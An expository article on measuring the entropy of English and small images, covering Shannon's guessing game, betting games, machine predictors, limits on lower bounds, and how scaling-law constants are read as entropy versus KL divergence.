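The subject reads a passage up to some point and guesses the next letter. The subject keeps guessing until the guess is right, and the experimenter records the number of guesses. Shannon ran this experiment on 100 passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, with up to 14 preceding letters known, and then ran a similar test with about 100 letters known. In the second test, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100 and the second guess 7 times. The other 13 letters took between 4 and 14 guesses each.

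The upper bound comes from a thought experiment. Suppose the subject had an identical twin who would always make the same guesses. Given only the list of guess numbers, the twin could reconstruct the passage: if the list has a 4, the twin's fourth guess is the right letter. Once the past is known, the guess number and the letter therefore carry the same information, and they have the same conditional entropy. Ignoring the past can only raise the entropy of the guess numbers, so if q_i is the share of letters that took i guesses,

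H(next | past) ≤ −Σ q_i log₂ q_i

This holds however badly the subject guesses. A poor guesser just gets a higher bound.

The lower bound needs an ideal guesser, one who names the letters in order of their true probability in every context. Write those probabilities as p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ and so on. Any such falling list is a mixture of flat ones: with weight i(p_i − p_{i+1}), the next letter is equally likely to be any of the top i. A flat list of i letters has entropy log₂ i, and the entropy of a mixture is at least the average entropy of its parts. The weights are linear in the probabilities, so averaging over all contexts simply replaces each p_i with q_i:

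H(next | past) ≥ Σ i (q_i − q_{i+1}) log₂ i

The bounds differ because sources with different entropies can produce the same distribution of guess numbers. For the two-state chain, which repeats its last symbol 90% of the time, an ideal guesser needs one guess in 90% of cases and two in the other 10%. The upper bound is 0.469 bits, which is the chain's exact entropy rate, and the lower bound is 2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 bits. A second source, whose next symbol is certain 80% of the time and a coin toss the other 20%, gives the same 90/10 split when the guesser knows which case applies, but its entropy is 0.2 bits.

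Shannon's upper and lower bounds on the entropy of English were 1.3 and 0.6 bits per letter when about 100 preceding letters were known. He smoothed the counts before calculating these bounds, which affected the results. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* gets 1.24 and 0.65 bits from the raw counts, and 1.43 and 0.68 after a different, admittedly crude smoothing. Shannon's results for shorter contexts are noisy too. His upper bound rises from 1.7 bits for the 14th letter of a passage to 2.1 for the 15th, although extra context cannot raise the true entropy.

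Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, repeated Shannon's guessing game online with 683 subjects, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Shannon's only subject was reportedly his wife. To test the effect of sample size, they fitted a curve to random subsets of the data and extrapolated the upper bound to unlimited context. With 100 sessions the result averaged 1.34 bits, and with 1,000 it was 1.41. A small sample tends to miss the rare letters that take many guesses, which makes the bound too low, so Shannon's 1.3 may be an underestimate.

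The lowest upper bound that Ren and colleagues measured directly was 1.41 bits, for the 70th letter. They got their main figure, 1.22 bits, by extrapolating from the 1,000 sessions with the fewest guesses per letter. Choosing sessions this way favours easy sentences as well as good guessers, so 1.22 is better read as an estimate than as a bound.

### Betting on the next letter

A guess number records the order of a subject's guesses but not how confident the subject was. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King fixed this by having people bet. The player divides all their capital among the 27 characters. The stake on the correct character pays 27 for 1 and the player loses the rest. After n letters, a starting capital of 1 has become

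S_n = 27ⁿ · b(x₁ … x_n)

where b is the product of the fractions staked on the letters that occurred. Rearranging gives the estimate that Tune (2013), in *Information Theory*, presents in a lecture at the University of Adelaide:

log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ S_n = −(1/n) log₂ b(x₁ … x_n)

The right-hand side is the player's NLL per letter, with the stakes as probabilities. The game therefore measures a person's loss the same way a test set measures a language model's. In the earlier example, where the next symbol is certain 80% of the time, a player could stake everything on the certain symbols and split the capital evenly otherwise. This would give a loss of 0.2 bits per symbol, compared with the guessing game's upper bound of 0.469.

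Twelve people bet on 75 letters from the Jefferson biography and scored between 1.29 and 1.90 bits per letter. Their average winnings correspond to 1.34 bits per letter, the figure Tune gives. Averaging the winnings is the same as averaging the twelve players' probabilities for the whole passage, so the resulting total can exceed the best player's by at most log₂ 12 bits. Over 75 letters that is about 0.05 bits per letter, and 1.29 + 0.05 = 1.34. A more elaborate way of combining the bets lowered the estimate to 1.25.

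Ren and colleagues also tried the betting game online, but most subjects gave up because they had to set odds on all 27 characters for every letter. The main weakness of Cover and King's result is that it rests on 75 letters from one book, which is a very small sample of English even if the players predicted them as well as anyone could.

### Machine predictors

Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, replaced people with a trigram model, a program that predicts each word from the two before it. They trained it on 583 million words of news, encyclopedias, novels, parliamentary debates and office correspondence. They tested it on the Brown Corpus, which contains about six million characters of samples from 500 documents published in 1961. The loss was 1.75 bits per character.

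The trigram model's bound is not directly comparable with Shannon's 1.3 bits, because the model had to predict 95 printable characters, including the capitals, digits and punctuation that Shannon left out. The larger alphabet explains only part of the difference. Capitalisation accounted for 0.04 bits per character and spacing for 0.02, while punctuation's share is included in the 1.61 bits for choosing words and punctuation marks. The model's short context also raised the bound, and Brown and colleagues thought that people would probably predict English better.

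Neural networks eventually caught up with the human results. Ren and colleagues cite a score of 1.08 bits per character for the 2019 network Transformer-XL on Wikipedia text reduced to Shannon's 27 characters. The guessing game used the same alphabet but different text, and the network could use several hundred characters of context.

The most detailed measurements of how context improves prediction come from Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), *Large language models and the entropy of English*. They used three published models, OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model they trained themselves on at most a hundredth as much data. All four are small by current standards. For each model, they measured how the code length, which is the average NLL of the next token, changed with the amount of preceding text given to the model. They then converted the results from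 per token to per character.

The main test text was C4, a large public collection of web pages, and each model's curve is an average over 30,000 strings. With 100 characters of context, the code lengths were within Shannon's bounds. They kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the models agreed almost perfectly. The fourth, the researchers' own, did somewhat worse but followed the same trend. The models disagreed much more with fewer than 100 characters of context.

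Scheibner and colleagues then used OLMo 2 to compare kinds of text, with 61,280 strings from C4, 83,360 from English Wikipedia and 6,220 from a collection of poetry. The curves for C4 and Wikipedia were still falling well beyond 1,000 characters. Code lengths for poetry were considerably higher and seemed to level off. The plateau is less certain than the difference in level, because there were far fewer poetry strings and they were half as long, at about 8,000 characters.

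Scheibner and colleagues also computed the average entropy of each model's own forecasts. With long contexts, it closely matched the code length for three of the four models. Qwen3's forecast entropy was systematically lower than its code length, a sign of overconfidence, even though its code length agreed with the others'. They note that a match does not prove a model is close to the true distribution, because a calibrated model that misses information would also show one.

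Scheibner and colleagues checked whether the long decline was a peculiarity of the models by counting pairs of characters at a fixed distance in the raw text, with no model involved. In C4, the mutual information between two characters was small but still measurable thousands of characters apart, and it fell roughly as distance to the power −0.12. This shows that distant parts of a text are related, but not that looking that far back improves prediction. The evidence for that is the falling code length. In the two-state chain, for example, symbols ten places apart are correlated, but earlier symbols don't improve prediction once the last symbol is known.

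It is unclear why a long context helps. Characters may depend directly on distant characters, as when a name recurs after several pages, or a long context may let the model identify something that stays fixed throughout the document, such as its topic or style. Scheibner and colleagues point out that if the second explanation is right, the entropy that remains once the topic is known must be less than half a bit per character. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) develops a version of this explanation. Its analysis assumes that the slow decline comes from uncertainty about the effective grammar of the text, and fits points read off the published curve.

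### Stories, tokens and trees

Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, measured the loss of a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on 925 stories posted on Reddit. They added up the NLL of all the tokens in each story, then fitted a straight line to these totals against story length. The slope was 2.56 nats per token.

That is 3.69 bits per token. Zhong and colleagues assume 3 to 4 characters per token, which gives between 0.92 and 1.23 bits per character. The true value is probably closer to the lower end, since Scheibner and colleagues counted 4.03 characters per token in narrative text with the tokenizer of Llama 3.2. The uncertainty in this conversion is larger than many differences between models.

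| Predictor | Text | Alphabet | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person guessing (Shannon) | Biography | 27 characters | 1.3 |
| Twelve people betting (Cover and King) | Same biography | 27 characters | 1.25 combined |
| 683 people guessing (Ren and colleagues) | Newspaper | 27 characters | 1.41 |
| Trigram model (Brown and colleagues) | Mixed prose from 1961 | 95 characters | 1.75 |
| Transformer-XL | Wikipedia | 27 characters | 1.08 |
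| Llama-3.3-70B (Zhong and colleagues) | Reddit stories | Unrestricted | About 0.9 to 1.2 |

Zhong and colleagues also tried to explain the value of the loss. They model a text as a tree. The text divides into at most K chunks, such as the main episodes of a story, and each chunk divides in the same way, down to single tokens. They assume that every arrangement of the divisions is equally likely. The entropy of such a random tree grows in proportion to the number of tokens, and for K = 4 it is about 2.5 nats per token, close to the measured 2.56.

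They chose K = 4 by having language models divide 50 of the stories into meaningful chunks and finding the K that best reproduced the chunk sizes, not by matching the loss. The best value was 2 or 3 for children's stories, 4 for the Reddit fiction and 6 for modern poetry, and the measured losses rose in the same order.

Zhong and colleagues do not claim that Llama is an almost perfect model of the stories, and their results do not imply it. Matching the typical sizes of chunks does not show that the splits in real trees are independent, and any dependence between the splits would lower the entropy of the trees below the theory's value. If real trees were exactly as random as the theory assumes, and a text determined its tree, the entropy of the text could not be lower than the entropy of the tree. The entropy of the stories would then lie between 2.5 and 2.56 nats per token, and Llama would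 be an almost perfect model of them.

The theory also counts differences that nobody could see in a text, because some of the K chunks may be empty and arrangements that differ only in which chunks are empty count separately. With K = 4, two tokens have ten arrangements, giving an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. A reader of the divided text could see only whether the pair had been split, a distinction with an entropy of 0.67 nats. The theory may still help explain why poetry is harder to predict than a children's story, but the agreement between 2.5 and 2.56 is not evidence that Llama's KL divergence is small.

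### What a falling bound leaves open

If a new model scored 1.0 bits per character on the Brown Corpus, where the trigram model scored 1.75, its KL divergence could be anywhere from zero to 1.0 bits. A lower score from a later model would prove that some of the 1.0 bits had been KL divergence. If no later model scored lower, that would not prove that the KL divergence was zero, because researchers may not have found the better predictor yet.

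Agreement between models is not much better evidence. Three of the models that Scheibner and colleagues tested have nearly the same code length at long range, but all three are Transformers trained on enormous amounts of web text, and may well fail to capture the same structure. In the model they trained themselves, the loss quickly settled near its final value with short contexts but improved much more slowly with long ones. This suggests that a trained model's remaining KL divergence is most likely to come from long-range structure.

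One could instead extrapolate the curve of code length against context. In 1990 the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg argued that Shannon's data fit a curve proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of preceding letters. If that trend continued indefinitely, the entropy rate of English would be zero. The curves that Scheibner and colleagues measured fall much more slowly, though they don't rule out a limit of zero.

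Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, measured how much the code length falls each time the context doubles. The unknown limit cancels in this difference, so they didn't need to estimate it. They tested models with up to 70 billion parameters on long documents and found gains at every length scale they measured. The gains shrank by a roughly constant factor with each doubling. If that factor were 0.8 and never changed, all future gains would add up to five times the next one, and subtracting this sum from the current code length would give the limit. This estimate would depend entirely on the pattern continuing beyond the measured range, and the constants that researchers fit to scaling laws have the same problem. The measured gains also depend on how well the models use distant text, so they reflect both the structure of English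 and changes in KL divergence.

### The limit on lower bounds

A good lower bound on the entropy would settle the matter, since the gap between it and a model's loss would cap the KL divergence. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that data alone cannot provide a useful one. Consider any method that takes N independent samples, looks at how often items repeat, and reports a number that is below the true entropy with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the source. Then for N ≥ 50 and any k ≥ 2, the number it reports is at most

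ln(2kN²) nats

with probability at least 1 − δ − 1.01/k. For a trillion samples and k = 100 this is about 61 nats, or 87 bits. The limit applies to a whole sample, not to each character. If the samples are passages of 1,000 characters, the method can guarantee at most 0.087 bits per character, even if the true figure is ten times higher. Doubling the number of samples adds only 2 bits to the limit. To guarantee 1,000 bits per passage, someone would need about 10¹⁵⁰ samples.

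The proof relies on the same reasoning as the birthday paradox. Suppose a source picks passages at random from a library of 2 × 10²⁶ different passages of ordinary English. Its entropy is log₂(2 × 10²⁶), or about 87 bits per passage. Among a trillion passages from this source, the chance that any two are identical is only about 0.25%, so the sample looks just like one from a source with vastly more passages. A method that works for every source cannot rule out this one, so it cannot report more than 87 bits. McAllester and Stratos extend the argument to sources with unequal probabilities by keeping the most probable items and replacing the long tail of rare ones with a limited number of equally likely items.

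A model's cross-entropy is an upper bound on the entropy of the text, and it can be estimated reliably from samples. If the model's NLL never exceeds F for any sample, then the average over N samples is within F · √(ln(2/δ) / 2N) of the true cross-entropy with probability at least 1 − δ. A model of 1,000-character passages that falls back on a uniform choice among 95 characters has an F of about 6,570 bits. With a million passages, its measured loss is accurate to about 0.011 bits per character at 99% confidence. Lower bounds are harder to establish because they require ruling out every possible better model, while one good model is enough to prove an upper bound. McAllester and Stratos remark that proving a lower bound on entropy would amount to proving that superintelligence, in the sense of a model that predicts dramatically better than current ones, does not exist.

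Shannon nevertheless gave a lower bound of 0.6 bits per letter from only 100 predictions. He could do so because he assumed that a person ranks the possible letters about as well as an ideal predictor would, which data from the source cannot establish. Suppose his passages had come from the library. After a hundred or so letters, an ideal predictor that knew every passage in it would usually have identified the right one and would be almost certain of the rest. A human reader would still be right about 80% of the time, so the formula would still give 0.6 bits, although the true entropy would be close to zero. If someone guessed letters at random in a completely predictable text, the formula would give a "lower bound" of 4.75 bits, although the true entropy would be zero.

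Shannon saw that imperfect guessing raises the formula's estimate of the entropy, but argued from rough calculations that a second error lowers it by more. The formula is exact only if, in every context, some set of letters is equally likely and all others are impossible. Real contexts aren't like that, and the difference makes the estimate too low. He may have been right for 100 letters of context, but his argument depends on a judgement about how good human readers are at guessing. It also gives no lower bound for someone who has read the previous 10,000 characters.

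Counting sequences without such assumptions tends to produce numbers that are far too low, because when a long context occurs only once in a corpus, the counts make the next word look certain. In *Entropy in Large Language Models*, Scharringhausen (2026) calculated conditional entropies from counts with contexts of up to six symbols, fitted a curve to them and extrapolated. This gave 0.716 bits per word for written American English, less than a fifth of Llama's loss per token on the Reddit stories. Scharringhausen acknowledges that the corpus of 11.5 million words is probably too small for this method. For some of the computer-generated text in the study, the extrapolated entropy was negative, which is impossible for words.

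### Which English?

These estimates all treat English as a single source, but its entropy depends on which texts are included. Shannon's subjects did worse on newspapers, scientific writing and poetry than on ordinary literary prose, and he warned that estimates over longer stretches would depend increasingly on the type of text. Scheibner and colleagues tested only strings of 93 common characters and left out web documents shorter than their test length, so their result for C4 applies only to long documents in common characters.

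Context length is also part of the definition. If the entropy estimate keeps falling as context grows throughout a document, no single number is "the entropy of English" in practice. The same model will have a higher loss on a test that includes the openings of many short documents than on one that scores only text deep inside long documents.

Differences between genres are hard to interpret for another reason. The higher code length of poetry compared with web text may come from higher entropy, or from a larger KL divergence because the models have seen less poetry. Scheibner and colleagues say that they cannot tell whether the differences are inherent in the texts or reflect the models' training data.

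It is a more serious problem if the training data include the test text itself. Brown and colleagues emphasised that their bound was valid only because they built the model without knowledge of the test sample. Even limiting the alphabet to characters that occurred in the sample would have lowered the score unfairly. Human subjects can also cheat, and Ren and colleagues could not stop theirs from searching for the sentences online.

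For models trained on much of the public web, this is a practical problem. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.90 bits per character on new text, but has memorised 5% of the test set and predicts that part almost perfectly. Its measured loss is about 0.855 bits. If the true entropy is 0.88 bits, the supposed upper bound is below it. Memorisation could also make the loss fall as the context grows, because a model may need part of a document before it can predict the rest from memory. This would look much like the long decline that Scheibner and colleagues found. C4 is public, and they trained their own model on a filtered subset of it.

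To guard against this they included BBC news articles, which carry dates. The training data for Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 end in December 2023, and those for their own model in 2022, so they cannot include articles first published after those dates. (The cutoff for Qwen3 is unknown, but was probably in 2024.) They ran all four models on the BBC articles and eight other collections, with contexts of up to 2,000 tokens, and report that the consistent trend was a continuing fall in code length. They do not give separate losses for articles from before and after each cutoff, a comparison that would show how much memorisation lowers the loss. Even new articles may quote older ones or repeat standard background paragraphs. New articles also contain names and events that were not in the training data, which may raise the model's loss, and some of that increase would be KL divergence.

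## Small images and the entropy read off a scaling curve

McAllester and Stratos proved that samples alone cannot guarantee a useful lower bound on entropy, but we can still estimate entropy if we assume something about how models improve. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained image models of many sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they used more computing power. They took the level at which the curve flattens as the entropy of the images, and a model's loss above that level as its KL divergence.

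### Images as sequences of numbers

The data were about 100 million web images from the YFCC100M collection, shrunk to 8×8, 16×16 or 32×32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, green and blue value between 0 and 255, so an image is a sequence of 192, 768 or 3,072 whole numbers. The models were Transformers that predicted each number from the ones before it, row by row, as a language model predicts tokens. A model that gave all 256 values the same probability would score ln 256, or 5.55 nats, per value and 1,065 nats for an 8×8 image.

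The smallest model had about 12,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and each later model was about eight times as large as the one before. Henighan and colleagues saw no gap between the loss on training images and on new ones, so memorisation is not a concern here.

### A constant plus a power law

They measured computing power in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. For each budget C they took the lowest loss that any model had reached, and fitted the formula

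L(C) = L∞ + (C₀/C)^α

The constant L∞ is the irreducible loss. The power-law term is the reducible loss, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks.

The floor of a scaling curve can be estimated before any model reaches it. Suppose three models of 8×8 images have losses of 640, 621 and 611.5 nats, and each used 38 times as much compute as the one before. The loss fell by 19 nats and then by half as much, 9.5. If each further step halves the drop again, the remaining drops add up to 9.5 nats and the curve levels off at 602. As with the gains from longer context in English, this works only if the pattern continues.

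Henighan and colleagues then proposed this reading:

L∞ ≈ H(p) and (C₀/C)^α ≈ KL(p‖q)

The identity guarantees that the loss minus the entropy is the KL divergence. It does not guarantee that the fitted constant is the entropy. For that, they had to assume that with unlimited data, and then unlimited model size and compute, a Transformer could match the source exactly. (Data come first in this order so that even an enormous model never overfits.)

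The entropy estimate depends heavily on this assumption. For 100 million images and k = 100, McAllester and Stratos's limit on guaranteed lower bounds is about 42 nats per image, while the fitted constant for 8×8 images is 602.

### Nearly perfect at 8×8, far from it at 32×32

The table gives the fitted constants and the reducible loss that the formulas imply at 10 petaflop-days. At that budget, the best model size according to the paper's fits is between one and two billion parameters at all three resolutions.

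| Image size | Constant (nats per image) | Constant (nats per colour value) | Reducible loss at 10 petaflop-days (nats per image) | Extra compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 602 | 3.13 | 2.7 or 4.2 | 38 times |
| 16×16 | 2,026 | 2.64 | 30 | 76 times |
| 32×32 | 6,806 | 2.21 | 350 | About 1,000 times |

The constants per image and per value agree up to rounding, since 3.13 × 192 is 601 and the constant per image is 602. The constant per value falls as the images get larger, presumably because neighbouring pixels in a finer image are more alike.

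The reducible loss at 8×8 has two figures because the paper's formulas disagree. The formula per image is (C/1,900)^(−0.19), which gives 190^0.19 ≈ 2.7 nats at C = 10 petaflop-days. The formula per colour value, multiplied by the 192 values in an image, gives 4.2 nats. The two formulas agree at the other two resolutions. Converting the 8×8 formula from values to images should give 19,000 where the paper prints 1,900, so 1,900 is probably a misprint and 4.2 the better estimate.

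If the entropy read off the scaling curve is right, a model with a KL divergence of 4.2 nats gives a typical image about 1/67 of its true probability, and a compression program built on the model would use about 6 bits more than the roughly 870 that an image needs. Henighan and colleagues concluded that billion-parameter models may capture the distribution of 8×8 images nearly perfectly.

At 32×32 the formula gives (C/(2.7 × 10²⁶))^(−0.1), or about 350 nats at the same budget. That is only 5% of the total loss, but it corresponds to a factor of about 10¹⁵² in the probability of a typical image. Reducing it to 1 nat would take 2.7 × 10²⁶ petaflop-days according to the formula, which is out of the question. (How many of these nats would make a visible difference to generated images is another matter.)

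The constant also depends on how the images are represented. Henighan and colleagues used a separate network to convert 64×64 images into 256 or 1,024 codes, and trained Transformers on the codes. The constants were 1,047 and 3,246 nats per image, well below the 6,806 for 32×32 pixels, even though the original images had a higher resolution. The codes leave out much of the images' detail, so these constants estimate the entropy of the codes, not of the images.

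### What a flat curve can hide

According to the paper's formula for loss against model size, the reducible loss of the 32×32 models falls by 45% between ten million and a billion parameters, from about 650 to 360 nats. The total loss falls by only 4%, from about 7,410 to 7,110 nats, because it includes a large constant. A plot of total loss therefore makes it look as if the models barely improve beyond about ten million parameters.

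The remaining nats may also include the most useful ones. A label that assigns an image to one of a thousand categories carries at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is about 0.1% of the loss on a 32×32 image. In a separate experiment, Henighan and colleagues found that billion-parameter models extracted about 8 nats of information about a 32×32 image from its caption. A model could therefore learn a lot about what pictures show while its total loss barely fell.

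To test whether this happens, Henighan and colleagues turned their 32×32 image models into classifiers. They replaced each model's last layer and trained the whole network further on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, also at 32×32. Classification loss and error rate both kept falling as a power law in model size, well past the size at which the generative loss had flattened. Pretraining on unlabelled images helped the big models a lot but the small ones hardly at all. Large networks trained only on classification overfitted. The researchers inferred that the "last few bits" above the irreducible loss contain a great deal of semantic information.

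Classification can also improve when there is no KL divergence left to remove. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained networks to fill in hidden words in artificial languages with known entropy. Once the loss was close to the entropy, they trained a simple classifier on each network's internal activations. Larger networks still did better than smaller ones with practically the same loss, by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% in three languages. In one of these languages, which had an entropy of 3.196 nats, a classifier using a network with a loss of 3.204 reached 89.9% accuracy on one task. A classifier using a look-up table of the exact probabilities, which has a KL divergence of zero, reached only 71.2%.

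A classifier's performance depends partly on how a network arranges information internally, which the loss does not measure. The ImageNet result therefore shows that a flat generative loss is a poor reason to stop scaling, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the last few hundred nats. Henighan and colleagues mention that pretraining may simply protect large networks from overfitting.

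The split of compute between model size and data that minimizes the loss can differ from the one that is best for other abilities. In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers on 32×32 images and studied how to make this split as the compute budget C grows. They found that model size should grow as C^0.55 for the lowest loss, but as C^0.49 for filling in the missing bottom half of a picture, which leaves more of the budget for data.

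### Loss on a second collection of images

Henighan and colleagues also tested the YFCC100M models on ImageNet pictures without any further training. The loss again followed a constant plus a power law, and it depended on a model's size only through its loss on YFCC100M. With unlimited scale, these models would reproduce the YFCC100M distribution, not the ImageNet one. The identity then gives the floor as

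L∞(ImageNet) = H(ImageNet) + KL(ImageNet‖YFCC100M)

For example, suppose a model has perfectly learned a source that emits A, B, C and D equally often. Its loss on Shannon's four-letter source would level off at 2 bits, and the curve would not show that 0.25 bits of this were divergence between the two sources.

Separating the entropy and KL terms for ImageNet would require an independent estimate of its entropy, which would have to come from a second scaling curve for models trained on ImageNet itself. Henighan and colleagues could not easily produce that curve because of overfitting. They suggest that studying how the loss changes with the amount of data might provide the entropy estimate.

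In their experiments on mathematics problems, each question determines its answer, so the entropy of the answer given the question is zero. On test problems that went beyond the training problems, the fitted constants were nonetheless 0.28 nats per character for loss against model size and 0.14 for loss against compute. A good fit with a positive constant can therefore occur when the entropy is zero. This doesn't refute the interpretation of the constant as entropy for YFCC100M, where the training and test images came from the same source.

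### How firmly the data fix the constant

One could fit the same kind of curve to loss against model size, but that requires training every model until it stops improving. The largest models had not fully converged, so their losses were somewhat too high for their size, which could bend the curve and shift the constant. Henighan and colleagues therefore preferred to separate the two terms using loss against compute, which uses only the best loss at each budget, whether or not the model could have improved with more training. The two fits give similar constants: 3.12 and 3.13 nats per value at 8×8, 2.64 for both at 16×16, and 2.20 and 2.21 at 32×32.

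According to Yan and colleagues, Henighan and colleagues fitted the compute curve using losses from the middle of long training runs in place of the final losses of shorter ones. This exaggerates the benefit of larger models relative to more data. For 32×32 images, Henighan and colleagues' fit has the best model size growing as C^0.65 instead of C^0.55. The substitution could also distort the curve used to estimate the constants.

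A third estimate, from loss against the amount of training data, gives a constant of 599 nats for 8×8 images, compared with 602 from compute, and 2,013 for 16×16, compared with 2,023 (the paper's table has 2,026). Henighan and colleagues treat this agreement as a check on their results. It is a good check on the entropy, since the estimates differ by about half a per cent. But the 3-nat difference for 8×8 images is about as large as the entire estimated KL divergence of the best models at that size, so their KL divergence is roughly twice as large if the entropy is 599 rather than 602.

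The data-size curve also raises doubts about the forecasts. A model that makes one pass over a set of images cannot reach a lower loss than the best fully trained model for that set. At 16×16, the fits imply that the data should grow only 1.8 times when compute grows tenfold. The compute curve would eventually drop below the lowest loss that so little data allows, so at least one of the trends must break down. Henighan and colleagues suspect that the compute curve eventually bends to follow the data curve, which falls more slowly. In that case, even 2.7 × 10²⁶ petaflop-days underestimates the compute needed for 32×32 images.

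The constant is more uncertain at 32×32 because the curve is further above it. A curve with a constant 100 nats lower and an exponent of 0.087 instead of 0.1 gives the same losses at 10⁻⁵ and 10 petaflop-days, two budgets a million-fold apart. Halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, the two curves differ by about 21 nats, or 0.3% of the loss. But the second curve implies a KL divergence of 450 nats instead of 350 at 10 petaflop-days, and over 100,000 times as much compute to reduce the divergence to 1 nat.

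In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found the same problem by systematically searching for all curves that fit a set of losses almost equally well. In one synthetic example, two curves had fitting errors within 1% of the minimum, but at 300 times the largest training budget, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75. The usual software returns only one such curve, without indicating that others exist.

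### If the architecture has a limit of its own

More data points would narrow the range of constants. They would not help if Transformers cannot match the source even at unlimited size. Let K be the lowest KL divergence that any model of the chosen kind can reach. The loss then levels off at

L∞ = H(p) + K

and the reducible loss is the KL divergence minus K. The curve looks the same whatever K is.

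Suppose, for example, that a model of the two-state chain, which repeats its last symbol 90% of the time, ignores the past and only estimates how often 0 and 1 occur. As its training data grow, its estimates approach 1/2 each and its expected loss approaches 1 bit. The excess over 1 bit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the number of symbols seen, so the loss curve is almost exactly a constant plus a power law. Someone who read the constant as the entropy would get 1 bit instead of 0.469 and would wrongly conclude that the model was nearly perfect.

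Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found a hint of this in real networks. They trained Transformers with only two layers and a context of 100 tokens on web text. The usual formula gave a constant of 2.80 nats per token, while the same formula gave 1.82 for published losses from much larger language models. The texts and the tokens were different, so the gap is not a clean measurement of K. Still, small and severely limited networks produced scaling curves of the familiar shape, with a floor that probably belongs partly to the networks. (Researchers also disagree about the constant for large language models.)

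A fitted scaling curve can include a constant even when the true floor is zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studies networks that compress another network's internal activations into a small number of active features and then reconstruct them. A large enough autoencoder could reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the researchers expected no irreducible loss, but the curves fitted substantially worse without a constant term. They tentatively suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that reconstruction of the least structured ones improves very slowly. On pure noise, the error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on real activations of similar size. With so small an exponent, making the autoencoder ten times larger removes less than 9% of the error, which is hard to tell from a constant over the range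 of a typical experiment.

Images could also have such a component, a regularity that Transformers learn extremely slowly, and the fit would count it as entropy. For the 8×8 images, the long, clean power law makes it likely that the loss of larger Transformers of the same kind would level off near 602 nats. Taking that figure as the entropy also requires the assumption about unlimited models. As with English, testing better models could show that the figure is too high, but not that it is too low.

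### Compression models with a billion parameters

The reading has spread to other fields. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion*, state the identity, equate the constant with entropy and the power-law term with the remaining modelling error, and apply the idea to networks that compress photographs. They trained five models with between 68.5 million and 1 billion parameters and tested them on 24 photographs. With N in billions of parameters, their fit is

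L(N) = 0.7172 · N^(−0.0147)

This formula has no constant. Li and colleagues describe it as a fit to the reducible part of the loss, with the floor normalised out, but they fitted the full losses. Taken literally, the formula implies that the loss would approach zero as size grows without limit, so it gives no estimate of entropy. Leaving out the constant also changes the exponent, which Barkeshli and colleagues found came out too small by a factor of nearly two for one family of language models.

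Five points cannot determine the missing constant, because the fitted loss falls by only 4% between the smallest and the largest model. A curve with a floor of 0.36, half the loss of the largest model, and an exponent of 0.029 stays within about 0.02% of the fitted curve over the whole range. For a model with 10 billion parameters, it forecasts a loss of 0.694, nearly the same as the original fit's 0.693. The floor therefore hardly affects the short-range forecast, even though it completely determines the split between entropy and KL divergence.

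The loss also differs from a plain NLL because the compression is lossy. One network turns the photograph into rounded numbers, and a second network reconstructs an approximate picture from them. The loss is the number of bits needed to store the rounded numbers plus a weighted penalty for errors in the picture. For any fixed encoder, the identity applies to the number of bits, which equals the entropy of the rounded numbers plus the KL divergence of the model that predicts them. But training changes the encoder, so this entropy is not a fixed property of the data. A better model can lower both terms by finding a more compact description of the photograph.

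The results are strong as engineering. At equal picture quality, the billion-parameter model used 24.2% fewer bits on the 24 photographs than VTM-22.0, the reference program for a leading conventional standard. The 68.5-million-parameter version used 15.3% fewer. Li and colleagues expect a saving of about 30% at 10 billion parameters.

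## Language-model scaling laws and their uncertain constant

The most widely used scaling law for language models also has a constant that researchers read as an entropy. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) wanted to know how to divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more training text. They trained over 400 Transformers, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final losses with

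L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. People call this the Chinchilla law, after the model with 70 billion parameters that the team then trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues expected E to correspond to the entropy of natural text. A/N^α is the loss added by a Transformer's limited size, even with perfect training, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited training. This law splits the KL divergence into these two terms, whereas the image curves had a single power law for all of it.

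### Approximation error and estimation error

The division compares three predictors. Let f* give the true next-token probabilities, let f_N be the Transformer with N parameters that has the lowest expected loss, and let f_{N,D} be the one that training on D tokens actually produces. Then

L(f_{N,D}) = L(f*) + [L(f_N) − L(f*)] + [L(f_{N,D}) − L(f_N)]

This is exact because the added terms cancel. L(f*) is the entropy of the next token given the context the model can see. The other two terms cannot be negative. The difference between L(f_N) and L(f*) is the KL divergence of the best model of that size, or **approximation error**. The last term is the extra KL divergence from limited data and imperfect training, or **estimation error**.

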